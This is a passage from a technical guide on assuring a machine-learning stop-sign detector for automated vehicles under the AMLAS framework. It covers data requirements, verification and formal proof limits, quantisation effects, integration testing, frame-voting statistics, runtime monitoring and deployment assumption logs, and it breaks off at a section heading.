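| DR2 | Relevance | All road signs in the images are ones found in the UK | Starts from German images and removes those with irrelevant signs |
| DR3 | Accuracy | Each box contains the whole stop sign, including any hidden part | Trains the labellers and checks a random sample |
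| DR4 | Balance | Every sign in the Highway Code has the same number of samples | Merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| DR5 | Completeness | The samples cover every viable combination of the conditions in MLR2 | Adds synthetic images to make up a shortage of heavy rain |

The evidence is a data log and the results of these checks. Each requirement leaves a gap that an assessor could reasonably ask about.

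Ashmore and colleagues used German signs in a system for UK roads as their example of data that are *not* relevant. Discarding the types of sign not used in the UK helps, but the remaining photographs still show German roads, where most signs stand on the right. A change of country can matter even when the types of sign match. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sign classifier trained on German images that was 96% accurate on German signs, but only 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese signs, although both of those tests included only types of sign that also appear in the German data.

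DR3 sets a minimum size for each box but no maximum, so a box around the entire image would satisfy it. Since SR3 depends on tight boxes, the labellers need an upper limit too. Labelling rules can make a large difference. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye scans in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after the researchers changed how they settled the labels. They had been taking a majority vote of three specialists, and switched to having the same specialists resolve their disagreements. (Wrong labels in the test data also distort the estimated failure rate, which is a matter for the later discussion of failure probabilities.)

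DR5 is the hardest to meet. The conditions in MLR2 form 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, less any that can't occur. One image of each would satisfy the wording, but estimating a detection rate takes far more. To conclude with 95% confidence that the detector finds at least 95% of signs in one combination, the team needs 59 independent images with no misses, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. For all 1,728 combinations, that is about 102,000 images of stop signs.

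Teams are unlikely to photograph so many, so they use synthetic images, as in the example. Ashmore and colleagues consider it an open problem to show that such images reflect the real world rather than quirks of the simulator. They also distinguish conditions in the environment from failures in the system. A fly on the camera lens is part of normal operation, whereas a cracked lens is a failure, and teams need to plan the data for each separately. DR5 covers only environmental conditions.

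Hawkins and colleagues accept that complete data can't be obtained for most practical systems. They want the team to identify what is missing and explain why the gap doesn't undermine the safety of the model.

DR4 makes training easier because the data include enough examples of rare signs, but it also means that signs appear at different rates in the data than on the road. Suppose the data contain 50 types of sign in equal numbers, with one sign per image, so 1 image in 50 contains a stop sign. In 10,000 images, a detector that finds 95% of stop signs and gives a false report in 1% of the other images makes 190 correct reports and 98 false ones, a precision of 66%. If only 1 frame in 1,000 on the road contains a stop sign, the same detector makes about 10 correct reports and 100 false ones in 10,000 frames, a precision of 9%.

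Any metric built on precision, including the one in MLR1, depends on the mix of images in the test. The rate in SR2 doesn't depend on how common stop signs are, but the team still has to measure it on ordinary frames, most of which show no sign.

### Three separate data sets

The team divides its data into three sets. Developers train and tune models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data. No one runs a model on the verification data until the developers consider it fit for release.

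The developers must not see the verification images. If they learn that the detector fails on a photograph of a sign behind a particular tree, they can add that photograph to the training data and produce a model that passes the test. The new model may be no better at finding other signs behind other trees.

Verification data also serve a different purpose, which is to find realistic ways to make the model fail. Paterson and colleagues write that these data need be neither balanced nor complete and will tend to contain too many difficult cases. This is hard to reconcile with their own argument pattern, in which G3.1 requires all three sets to be balanced and complete. A team that applied DR4 to its verification images would have to discard some of the most useful ones. It would do better to specify which data requirements apply to which set.

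The verification data contain so many difficult cases that the share of signs the detector finds in them isn't a good estimate of the share it will find on the road. To estimate the share on the road, the team has to record the results for each condition separately and know how common each condition is there.

### Model learning

G4.1 is the claim that the development of the model is sufficient. It depends on the chosen model meeting the ML safety requirements on the internal test data (G4.2). It also depends on the model development log, in which developers note each important decision and the reason for it. The log supports the claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are all appropriate (G4.5 to G4.7).

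In the example, the developers choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, because others have used it successfully for automated driving. To save time and computing power, they start from a network already trained for an automated truck. They apply standard techniques for improving training and log how much each one helps. Because training involves chance, they end up with many candidate networks that meet the requirements. They plot each candidate's misses against its false reports and pick one that no other candidate beats on both measures.

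The log is good evidence that the developers had reasons, but it can't establish that the reasons were sound. Success in another vehicle doesn't show that a model suits this one. A truck's camera, for example, sits higher than a car's and sees signs from a different angle. Paterson and colleagues expect the two driving scenarios to be similar enough to speed up learning without compromising safety, but only the test results can confirm it.

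Choosing the best of many candidates also inflates the internal test results. Suppose 100 candidates would each find 94% of signs in the long run, and the developers test them all on 1,000 images. If the candidates' errors were independent, the best score would be about 96% by luck, and a model that fails SR1 would appear to pass. In practice candidates tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the inflation. Testing the chosen model on the verification data avoids it, as long as nobody uses those data to choose between models.

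The log should also include the confidence threshold and the reason for choosing it. In an example entry from Hawkins and colleagues, developers set the threshold to keep false positives below a stated number. Without this entry, an assessor can't tell whether the tests and the vehicle use the same threshold.

### Independent verification and testing

In stage 5, the team must verify every ML safety requirement by testing, formal proof or both. For each requirement, G5.1 is the claim that the model satisfies it, and G5.2 is the claim that the verification was independent of development.

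Hawkins and colleagues say that the more critical the model is, the more independent its verification should be from its development. If the risk is modest, separate data may be enough, such as scans from different hospitals. If the risk is more serious, different engineers or even a different organisation may have to do the verification. The team records in a verification log what it did to keep the verification data from the developers.

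It is hard to keep verification data independent of development because AMLAS is iterative. When a model fails on verification images of fog, the developers need to know, and they will train the next version to handle fog better. If the team then verifies that version on the same images, the images are no longer wholly independent of its development. After a few rounds, the team needs new verification data.

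For the stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues add images from the extremes of each range in MLR2. They also add images of combinations of conditions that human drivers or earlier automated vehicles find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Where they can't obtain real images, they alter existing ones. The test results are evidence only if these images are adequate and the test computer is representative of the one on the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues include the second condition in the pattern as G5.6 but give no guidance on how to argue for it.

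In the example, the stated aim for fog is that the detector should be at least as good at spotting stop signs as a highly competent human driver. This aim differs from meeting MLR1 in fog, and a team would need data on human drivers to connect the two.

### What the fog limit of 0.5 means

To find how much fog the detector can tolerate, Paterson and colleagues propose a tool that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed for image classifiers. It adds artificial haze to an image by mixing each pixel *x* with a fog colour *C*:

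*x*′ = (1 − ε)*x* + ε*C*

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. The stop-sign detector's illustrative limit is ε = 0.5, where each pixel is halfway between its original colour and the colour of the fog. The team has to show that ε stays below this limit in normal operation.

ε is a property of an image, but an ODD describes fog by how far people can see. Fog also hides distant objects more than near ones. A visibility of 100 metres means that 5% of a beam of light travels that far without being absorbed or scattered. Under a simple physical model, a sign 20 metres away in such fog has an ε of about 0.45, which is within the detector's limit, while a sign 80 metres away has an ε of about 0.91, which is far outside it. To keep ε below 0.5 out to the 80 metres in SR1, the visibility must be at least about 350 metres. An ODD that permits "light fog" without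 specifying a visibility wouldn't be precise enough to support the argument.

Paterson, Wu and colleagues tried the method on six classifiers for seven German speed-limit signs. The classifier that was most accurate without haze, at 98.8%, was no longer the best once ε passed about 0.7. Accuracy on one speed limit hardly fell as the haze thickened, because both of the best models assigned even a completely blank image to that class. A stop-sign detector with the same flaw would appear to cope well with fog while reporting stop signs that weren't there.

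### Formal proof and its limits

Testing checks one level of haze at a time, so the model could fail at some level in between. Formal verification can rule this out for a given image. The engineer writes the network, the haze formula and the range of ε from 0 to some limit as mathematical constraints, and adds the condition that a wrong label scores at least as high as the right one. A program called a solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. If it proves that none exist, no level of haze up to the limit can change the model's answer for that image. If it finds some, they describe an image on which the model fails.

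The proof applies only to the images the engineer checks and to that formula for haze. Paterson, Wu and colleagues ran it on 30 images of one type of sign, using two small classifiers with accuracies of 81.6% and 84.7%. They used only testing for the 98.8% model. In all 30 cases, the proof gave the same haze limit as the tests. This agreement is mildly reassuring about the tests, although the researchers don't claim it would hold for every image.

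They also compared robustness to haze with the more usual property in formal verification, that no small pixel change of any kind alters the answer. For one sign, the 84.7% model withstood pixel changes three times as large as the other model did, but it failed at a lower level of haze (0.525 against 0.623). Choosing a model by a proof about arbitrary pixel changes may therefore lead to the wrong choice for a foggy road. In AMLAS, the team has to justify, in J5.2, that the property it proves adequately represents the safety requirement.

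Detectors are harder to verify than classifiers because they output many boxes, each with a position, a label and a score. *VerifIoU* (2024) presents a method for proving that the box around an airport runway stays close to the true one under small changes to the image. It leaves YOLO models and non-maximum suppression (the step in which a detector discards duplicate boxes) to future work. How far away the detection should be stable and how much overlap to require are also unresolved. For the stop-sign detector, those two numbers would connect a proof to SR1 and SR3.

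Size is another obstacle. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on detecting objects in sonar images, describes formal analysis of real-sized detectors as infeasible in most cases. The tools have since developed further, and the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report included a classifier with 138 million parameters. However, the competition's YOLO problems used a much smaller network than the original and images of 52 by 52 pixels. A full high-definition frame has about 770 times as many pixels. The property to be proved was also weaker than the stop-sign requirements. It required only that at least one box still identify the same object, so a proof would not rule out false reports elsewhere in the image or a box in the wrong place.

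Even the best verification tools can fail to reach a result on small images. Ladner and colleagues describe 60,000 problems involving six classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to be easy to verify. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, the tool that went on to win the competition failed to settle 2,994 of them. For one model, 14% of the problems remained unsolved. A safety case has to count the images that timed out as unverified, because a timeout is neither a proof nor evidence of a failure.

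The tools can also be wrong. Of the 13 in the competition, eight at least once gave an incorrect answer or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, the tool in fourth place 94 times and an early prototype 955 times. The organisers caught these errors by comparing the tools' answers and checking their counterexamples. A team that relies on a single tool cannot compare answers, so it should at least run a second one.

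Finally, many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. Ladner and colleagues note that when an input is very close to the boundary between two answers, the network's answer may depend on the software running it. Claim G5.8 in the AMLAS pattern covers such mismatches between the mathematical model and the real one, but Hawkins and colleagues leave it undeveloped, as they do G5.6.

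For now, most of the evidence for a full-size stop-sign detector has to come from tests. Formal proof can add a stronger guarantee for a narrow property of a small network, such as a separate classifier that double-checks the label on each box.

### What the model alone cannot show

Some allocated requirements can't be shown to hold by studying the model, however good the data and tests are. Hawkins and colleagues single out real-time targets, because a network's speed depends on the hardware it runs on. In their pattern, justification J2.1 must list every allocated requirement that the ML safety requirements don't fully capture, so that it can be addressed at the system level.

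SR1 is one of these, although it doesn't mention time. Suppose the camera delivers 30 frames a second and the vehicle's processor can handle only 10 of them. A detector that finds the sign in 95% of the frames it receives will then find it in about 32% of the frames the camera takes. This wouldn't affect whether the model meets MLR1 and MLR2, since they apply to a set of stored images that it can process at any speed.

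The network's processing time also matters, because at 80 km/h the vehicle travels 11 metres in half a second. If the network takes that long to process a frame, a sign 80 metres away in the frame is only 69 metres away when the decision software receives the result. The engineers chose 80 metres to leave enough room for braking.

Tests on separate photographs also can't show whether the detector repeatedly misses the same sign as the vehicle approaches it, or whether it stays accurate after engineers compress it for the vehicle's processor. DR1 relies on a judgement that two cameras are comparable, which nobody can confirm until the real camera is on the vehicle. All of these questions need evidence from the integrated component.

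## The deployment argument

The deployment branch of the safety case begins with claim G6.1, that the component still satisfies its allocated safety requirements once deployed in the system. For the stop-sign detector these are SR1, SR2 and SR3, rather than the ML requirements MLR1 and MLR2. The tests therefore have to run on the vehicle's own processor and camera, count missed signs and false reports, and measure position errors in metres.

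### Two versions of the argument pattern

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues divided G6.1 into two claims. The integration claim, G6.2, was that the component meets its requirements when engineers run the complete system through a set of operational scenarios. The operation claim, G6.3, was that the component continues to meet them in use.

Two subclaims support the operation claim. The first is that the system's design tolerates the errors that engineers predict (G6.6), which requires monitoring that detects those errors (G6.8) and an acceptable response to them (G6.9). The second is that the component's observed behaviour continues to satisfy the requirements (G6.7), for which readers are referred to other York guidance.

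Paterson and colleagues replaced this structure in 2025 with three claims. Any difference between the real platform and the one that developers assumed must not compromise the safety requirements (G6.2). Integration testing must show that the deployment is sufficient (G6.3). A process running throughout the component's life must acceptably manage any violation of a deployment assumption, meaning anything the developers assumed about the platform, the system or the environment (G6.4).

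| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Engineers check it during integration, but it has no separate claim | G6.2, with a validation report as evidence |
| Integration tests | G6.2, with a justification of the scenarios and a claim that any simulator is representative (G6.5) | G6.3, with a test plan and test results as evidence |
| Predicted errors | G6.6, G6.8 and G6.9 | No separate claim |
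| Operation | G6.3, partly left to other guidance | G6.4, with no evidence attached |
| Document labelled [DD] | Erroneous behaviour log | Deployment assumptions log |

The 2025 pattern handles platform changes better than the 2021 pattern, such as a new chip or software library that can alter the model's answers, but it is weaker on ordinary errors. SR1 allows the detector to miss the sign in 5% of frames, so a miss can happen while every deployment assumption holds, and G6.4 doesn't cover it. Paterson and colleagues write that the wider system needs recovery mechanisms, but their pattern has no claim that evidence of these mechanisms could support. A team using it should add the three 2021 claims about predicted errors.

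G6.4 also needs more support than the pattern provides. Paterson and colleagues suggest using the deployment assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. The log can show that each recorded assumption has a monitor, but not that the developers recorded every assumption.

The two versions use the same labels for different things, so a safety case should state which one it follows. On its page *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy still offers a tool from May 2022 that generates the safety case as a team works through the stages. The tool predates the revised pattern, so an assessor who knows only the 2025 paper could misread its output.

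### Validating the platform

According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), engineers develop the platform in parallel with the ML component, so the processor or camera can change after the ML developers have made assumptions about it. To validate the platform, engineers compare its final specification with the deployment assumptions log and explain why each difference is harmless. If the vehicle has a newer version of a software library, for example, they need evidence that it is compatible with the old one. Engineers can only find differences in things the log mentions.

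In the stop-sign example, the processor is the one specified, but the lighter software library still requires quantisation, which reduces the model's numerical precision. A common choice is 8-bit integers, which can represent only 256 values. The conversion software picks the step size between neighbouring values, often by running the model on a few hundred calibration images.

The effect on accuracy varies widely, so a team can't assume that figures from other models apply to its own detector. *BarkNet-Lite* (2026) describes a model that identifies trees from photographs of their bark. Converting it to TensorFlow Lite without quantisation left its accuracy unchanged at 95.91%, but full 8-bit quantisation reduced it to 84.27%. In *SIDE* (2026), the accuracy of a model that detects impostor sensors fell only from 99.98% to 98.2%.

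Quantisation can also disable a detector completely. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) moved a cucumber-measuring system from a laptop to two small computers. Its detector belongs to the YOLO family, like the one in the stop-sign example. When they quantised the whole network to 8 bits for a Raspberry Pi, it returned no detections on any of their images.

The cause was the output format. This detector puts box coordinates, which go up to 640, and confidence scores, which go up to 1, into a single array. Quantisation gave the whole array one step size, 7.71, so a confidence of 0.85 rounded to zero and every box fell below the threshold. Better calibration images wouldn't have helped, because covering the range up to 640 in 255 steps requires a step size of at least 2.5, and 0.85 still rounds to zero at that size.

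Kaur and colleagues fixed the problem by leaving the final part of the network at full precision. The average error in cucumber length rose from 0.82 to 1.12 centimetres, but with only seven cucumbers the increase could be due to chance. The broken version was the fastest they measured on that computer, at 793 milliseconds per image against 1,929 for the original, so a team that tested only speed would have preferred it.

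The repeat verification on the deployment hardware therefore has to show that the converted model still satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. Comparing overall scores isn't enough, because they can stay similar while individual results change. On the same stored images, the cucumber detector's outlines on the laptop and the Raspberry Pi had an average overlap (IoU) of only 0.82, and 0.45 in the worst case, yet the average length error was slightly lower on the Raspberry Pi. A stop-sign detector that finds 1,940 of 2,000 signs before conversion and 1,930 afterwards may have lost 10 signs, or lost 60 and found 50 new ones. The team should compare the results image by image and examine every sign the conversion lost.

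A stricter check is possible when the converted model can also run on a desktop computer. *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) describes a researcher who tested a sample of images and required every output number from one circuit board to equal the desktop result exactly. The researcher also counted outputs at the ends of the 8-bit range, where different calculations can produce the same number, and compared results from layers inside the network. If the outputs match exactly, the model's accuracy on a large desktop test is good evidence of its accuracy on the board; otherwise, the large test has to run on the board itself.

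Quantisation affects the development argument too. A formal proof about the original network doesn't apply to the converted one, because the weights have changed. The calibration images influence the deployed model, so they must not come from the verification data. If engineers try several quantisation settings and keep the one that scores best on the verification images, those images are no longer independent of development.

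Lower precision doesn't always make a model faster. The 8-bit model in *SIDE* took 18.5 seconds to process the test data, compared with 11.3 seconds for the unquantised one, although neither timing was taken on the target microcontroller. In *Tiny Collaborative Inference for Occlusion-Robust Object Detection* (2026), a different quantisation tool cut the time per frame from about 3.2 to 2.4 seconds on the same type of processor core.

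Processing time can also vary from frame to frame. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) warns of unpredictable delays when an accelerator chip can run only part of a network and leaves the rest to the main processor. Since the vehicle keeps moving during a delay, the team needs to know the longest processing time in each scenario as well as the average.

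### Testing the integrated component

An operational scenario is a sequence of events that the system might encounter in use, including its interactions with its surroundings. For example, the stop-sign vehicle might approach a sign at 50 km/h in rain, with a parked lorry hiding the sign until the vehicle is 40 metres away. This scenario tests whether the vehicle detects the sign in time to stop, whereas verification images test only whether the detector can find a sign in a picture. Hawkins and colleagues require a justification for the choice of scenarios (J6.1), because a system can pass many easy scenarios without being safe.

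Before it runs the tests, the team must also decide how to count errors. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists the choices, including whether one missed frame in the middle of an otherwise complete track counts as a miss. Testers also have to choose which moment to match each detection to. If they use the moment when the camera took the picture, the results exclude any processing delay. To include the delay, they have to use the moment when the detection becomes available to the decision software.

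The main kinds of integration test differ in which parts are real:

| | Camera images | Detector's processor | Vehicle's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Simulated | Usually simulated | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Usually simulated | Real | Simulated |
| Test track | Real, with staged scenes | Real | Real |
| Shadow operation | Real | Real | Controlled by a driver or an established system |

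*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) points out that labels such as "hardware-in-the-loop" don't specify exactly which parts are real. A safety case should list the real parts for each test. For example, a hardware-in-the-loop test that feeds computer-generated images to the vehicle's processor can reveal a slow processor but not a blurred lens.

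Simulation lets engineers repeat dangerous and rare situations, but it can mislead them. They gain false confidence if the simulated world is easier than the real one, and if it has unrealistic flaws, they spend time on failures that would never happen on the road. Hawkins and colleagues note that simulators often neglect sensor noise, such as the effect of reflections on a laser scanner. They therefore require evidence that the simulator represents the real operating environment.

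This evidence is often thin. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measured or tried to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Almost all (94%) reported some validation or measurement, but only 61 combined measures from more than one of four groups: sensor and perception output, driving system behavior, vehicle motion, and safety outcomes. Even if a simulator produces convincing images of stop signs, the detector may miss different signs in simulation than on the road. The team could check this by reconstructing some real approaches in the simulator and comparing the misses sign by sign.

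Other test tools need checking as well. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that test results have value in a safety case only if the methods and tools used to produce them have been validated. That includes the scenario database and the test-track equipment. If a dummy stop sign at the track is cleaner and more reflective than those on the road, good results at the track may not carry over to the road.

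**Controlled trials**, such as track tests with experienced drivers, let testers evaluate the whole system with extra safeguards in place. They also cover physical effects that are hard to simulate, such as the effects of worn brakes. However, testers can stage only a small number of signs and situations.

In **shadow operation**, the new detector software runs on ordinary roads and records what it would have done, before anything depends on its output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulator tests and before a limited release. It recommends full release only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the ability to revert to the old version.

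To find missed signs in the recordings, the team needs a separate record of where the signs were. If it uses the established detector's output, it will overlook any sign that both detectors missed. People could label the recorded video, or the team could compare the detections with the highway authority's sign inventory. Shadow operation also can't show what would happen after a mistake. If the new detector reports a stop sign that isn't there, the vehicle drives on, and the team doesn't learn how the following car would have reacted to sudden braking.

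### The erroneous behaviour log

In the 2021 version of AMLAS, engineers keep a log of the erroneous inputs the model might receive and the erroneous outputs it might produce. Erroneous inputs may come from noise, faults in other components, a complex environment or a deliberate attack. The engineers predict the erroneous outputs from internal tests and verification, and add more after integration testing. The system's designers then use the log to decide how the vehicle should respond to each error.

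Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who briefly disappears behind another object. People don't vanish, so the system can ignore a gap of a few frames in its detection of someone it has already seen. The stop-sign vehicle can do the same when a lorry passes in front of a sign.

This response works only if the detector has already found the sign. If it never recognises a sign with faded paint, the object database has no record of that sign. An entry that reads "detector misses stop sign" is therefore too vague to design a response from. It should also state what causes the error, how long the error is likely to last, and whether the same cause will affect the next frame.

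### Voting over frames

Hawkins and colleagues also describe a pedestrian detector that must be 80% accurate but can't achieve this in every frame. The system examines consecutive frames and accepts the majority result. In their view, this compensates for a possible error in any single image.

Suppose the system uses five frames and the detector is right in each with a probability of 0.8. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least three frames are right is

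10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.942

Voting therefore raises the accuracy from 80% to 94.2%. If the errors are fully correlated, the five frames are either all right or all wrong, and the accuracy stays at 80%. If the frames share a single outcome half the time and are independent the other half, the accuracy is 87.1%.

Consecutive frames are unlikely to be independent. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, the vehicle moves less than half a metre between frames. If faded paint or low sun hides the sign in one frame, it will probably do so in the next four.

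*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with brief misses, in which a detector loses an object in one frame but finds it in the frames just before and after. Voting corrects these misses. However, Motro and Ghosh, in *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), argue that detections at nearby times are highly correlated because the main causes of a miss are lasting features of the object and its surroundings. They gave each object in their tracking software a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to persist. Together with a similar change for false detections, this notably improved tracking with all three detectors they tried.

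Assuming that misses are independent can also make the object database discard a real object. In one example, the tracker gives a 99.9% probability that a car exists, and then the detector misses it three times in a row. If each miss has an independent probability of 5%, three in a row are so unlikely for a real car that the tracker's probability falls to 11%. If misses tend to persist, it falls only to 87.5%. A vehicle whose database assumed independence might discard a stop sign just before the vehicle needed to brake.

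The assumption has an even larger effect on a safety claim. Salay, Czarnecki, Kuwajima and colleagues built a safety case in *The missing link* (2021) for a laser-based detector that has to recognise a stopped car ahead. The tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more can interrupt braking for long enough to cause a crash. They therefore treat 14 or more misses in an approach of up to 55 frames as dangerous.

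In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 test frames. The researchers raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. Assuming each miss was independent of the others, they calculated that a dangerous sequence would occur in at most about 1 approach in 87,000. If the detector instead missed certain cars in every frame, a dangerous sequence could occur in 1 approach in 15 at the same 6.7% miss rate.

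The researchers recognise this problem. They consider independence appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where one miss probably means that all later detections will fail too. They add that errors due to rain may be independent from frame to frame, while errors due to a car's reflective surface will recur. They propose a separate formula for each kind of case, which requires engineers to know which kinds exist and how common they are.

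### How a detector can meet SR1 and miss one sign in twenty

SR1 requires the detector to find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames. Two very different detectors can achieve this average. One misses every sign in a random 5% of frames. The other finds 19 signs out of 20 in every frame and never finds the twentieth. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, the results are:

| | Scattered misses | Concentrated misses |
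|---|---|---|
| Frames in which the detector finds the sign | 95% | 95% |
| Five-frame votes that are right | 99.9% | 95% |
| Signs missed throughout the approach | Practically none | 1 in 20 |

The vehicle with the second detector would drive past one stop sign in twenty, unless something else on board recognised the sign. More frames, a faster camera or a longer vote wouldn't help.

The ambiguous wording of SR1 contributes to the problem. Paterson and colleagues require the detector to find "any stop sign" in 95% of frames. The second detector finds one sign in 0% of frames, so it fails if the requirement applies to each sign separately but passes if it applies to all frames together. Testers who pool their frames and report one percentage have chosen the weaker meaning, perhaps without noticing.

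The team has to report results for each sign to rule out the possibility that misses are concentrated on a few signs. At 50 km/h the vehicle covers 80 metres in just under six seconds, during which the camera takes about 170 frames. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the detector would miss a sign in about eight or nine frames per approach, and it would miss more than 25 frames in fewer than 1 approach in 100,000. A few signs with 50 or 100 misses would therefore show that misses are not independent.

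The team then needs enough different signs. By the same calculation as for test images, if the vehicle recognises 59 randomly chosen signs without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 20. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, the team needs 2,995 signs without a failure. Filming 20 signs for 170 frames each produces 3,400 frames but evidence from only 20 signs. Driving past the same sign again adds some evidence if the weather or light is different, but less than driving past a new one.

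A sign should count as recognised only if the decision software accepts it in time. On the slippery road in the earlier example, the vehicle needs about 32 metres to stop from 50 km/h, plus the distance it travels before braking. A detector that first finds the sign at 15 metres has failed, even though it found the sign in some frames. Recording the distance at which the software accepts each sign would reveal these late detections.

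False reports can also persist across frames. SR2 allows a false report in just under 1% of frames. If errors were independent and each group of five frames had a separate vote, a 1% rate would produce a false majority about once every five hours. But an advertising board that looks like a stop sign from one direction can cause false reports in frame after frame, every time the vehicle passes it. The team therefore needs to record where false reports occur as well as how many there are.

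When an error lasts throughout an approach, the vehicle needs information that doesn't depend on the same image. A map of known stop signs could help with faded paint, but not with a sign put up last week. The safety case would then have to show that the map and the detector rarely fail at the same sign.

### Monitoring the detector and reviewing its requirements

Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring. *Online monitoring* continuously checks the component's performance against its safety requirements while it is in use. If the component falls short, the system must recover, for example by switching to another component or operating mode. *Offline monitoring* checks for wider changes in the environment or the organisation that could make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

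Online monitoring can't measure SR1 directly. Recognizing that the detector has missed a sign requires another reliable way to identify signs, and a vehicle that had one wouldn't need the detector. The vehicle has to rely on indirect signals. It can compare detections with a map, check whether images resemble the training data, or measure conditions, such as light levels, that engineers have recorded as deployment assumptions.

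Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) developed a monitor of this kind in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*. It learns readable rules that link conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast to the detector's errors. It warns that the detector is unreliable when conditions match those in which errors were common. On the one dataset they tested, it improved safety more than the other monitors they compared, while keeping the vehicle available. Such a monitor can recognise difficult weather but may miss a single faded sign on a clear day.

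The response also has to be fast enough. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car hands control to a human driver when the light falls below a set level. That can work at dusk, when the light fades slowly. But if a driver needs five seconds to take over at 50 km/h, the car travels 69 metres first, so the handover comes too late for a stop sign 50 metres ahead.

Offline monitoring can find problems that no sensor on the vehicle would register. If the authorities raise the speed limit on one of the vehicle's routes from 50 to 80 km/h, the 80 metres in SR1 are no longer enough on a slippery road, but the online monitor will not detect the problem. Someone has to check the routes against the assumptions behind SR1.

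In the prostate cancer system, the hazards that the original hazard analysis had missed were found in this way, and the team returned to that analysis. The stop-sign team would have to do the same and change the required distance or limit the vehicle's speed. Retraining the detector to meet the old version of SR1 would leave the hazard in place.

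## Turning development assumptions into deployment checks

The development argument depends on many conditions, such as the top speed used to set SR1's 80 metres. The people who run the vehicle can check these conditions only if somebody has found them and recorded them in the deployment assumptions log.

### From argument element to log entry

In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) derive monitors from the safety case. They go through its evidence, assumptions, contexts and justifications to identify changes in the system or its environment that would invalidate the argument. In one example, a speech recogniser is trained on adult voices. The training data appear in the argument as a context, so the system needs a monitor that detects when the speaker isn't an adult.

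For the stop-sign detector, DR1 requires the images to represent those from the vehicle's camera. The team used a different camera that it judged comparable. Engineers can check that assumption at integration by filming the same scenes with both cameras. The assumption can also become false later if a garage replaces the vehicle's camera, so the vehicle should check which camera it has every time it starts. The log entry also needs to include the response to a different camera and the name of someone with the authority to carry it out.

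Paterson and colleagues derive the log from the system description. That would capture the camera and the processor, but could easily miss a condition that comes from the data, such as the design of British stop signs. Reading the argument element by element is more thorough and also reveals conditions in the evidence. For example, the verification results apply only to the confidence threshold used in the tests, which an integrator might later change.

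Five entries for the stop-sign vehicle might look like this:

| Assumption | Claim that depends on it | Check | Response | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Camera type:** the vehicle has the approved camera | The images represent what the detector receives (DR1) | Compare the cameras at integration; read the model number at every start | Keep automated driving off until the team has verified the detector with the new camera | Vehicle integration engineer |
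| **Light level:** it stays within the range in the tests | The detector is robust to changes in light (MLR2) | Light sensor and average image brightness | Hand over to the driver early, or stop in a safe place | Vehicle safety engineer |
| **Fog:** visibility is at least 350 metres | Haze stays below the detector's limit of 0.5 out to 80 metres (MLR2) | Visibility sensor and weather reports for the route | Reduce speed to suit the visibility | Fleet operations manager |
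| **Sign design:** stop signs look like those in the data | The data contain the signs found on UK roads (DR2) | Review changes to sign regulations; label a monthly sample of recorded signs | Keep vehicles off routes with the new design until the team has tested it | Data manager |
| **Software library:** the version is the one in the integration tests | Platform differences don't compromise the requirements (G6.2) | Compare version and checksum at every start; rerun a fixed set of images after an update | Go back to the previous version | Software release manager |

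Under the simple haze model used earlier, the detector stays within its limit in fog out to about 23% of the visibility distance. When visibility is 200 metres, that is 46 metres. If the brakes take a second to act and then slow the vehicle at 3 m/s², the vehicle can stop within that distance from about 50 km/h. When visibility is 100 metres, the figures are 23 metres and 33 km/h. The team can use these speeds for the fog response only if the safety case already justifies a shorter detection distance in fog, because SR1 as written requires 80 metres.

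The check can also be wrong. Picardi and colleagues suggest a simple moisture sensor for a road-sign classifier whose accuracy in fog is known from tests, but air can be as humid in light rain as in dense fog. *CUBICS* (2026) notes more generally that it may be uncertain whether a system is in rain or darkness. Engineers can allow for this with a margin. If a vehicle must slow down when visibility is below 350 metres, and its sensor may read up to 20% too high, it should slow down when the reading falls below 420 metres.

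The log is easier to maintain if software links each entry to the argument. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose attaching a monitor's identifier and condition to the GSN goal that depends on that condition. When the condition fails, the goal is marked "reopened" and the monitor's log is added to it. If a garage fits the wrong camera, an assessor could then find every claim that has lost support. In the paper, they implement only the design-time part, for a nuclear inspection robot, and the runtime part is still a proposal.

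### The log as a contract

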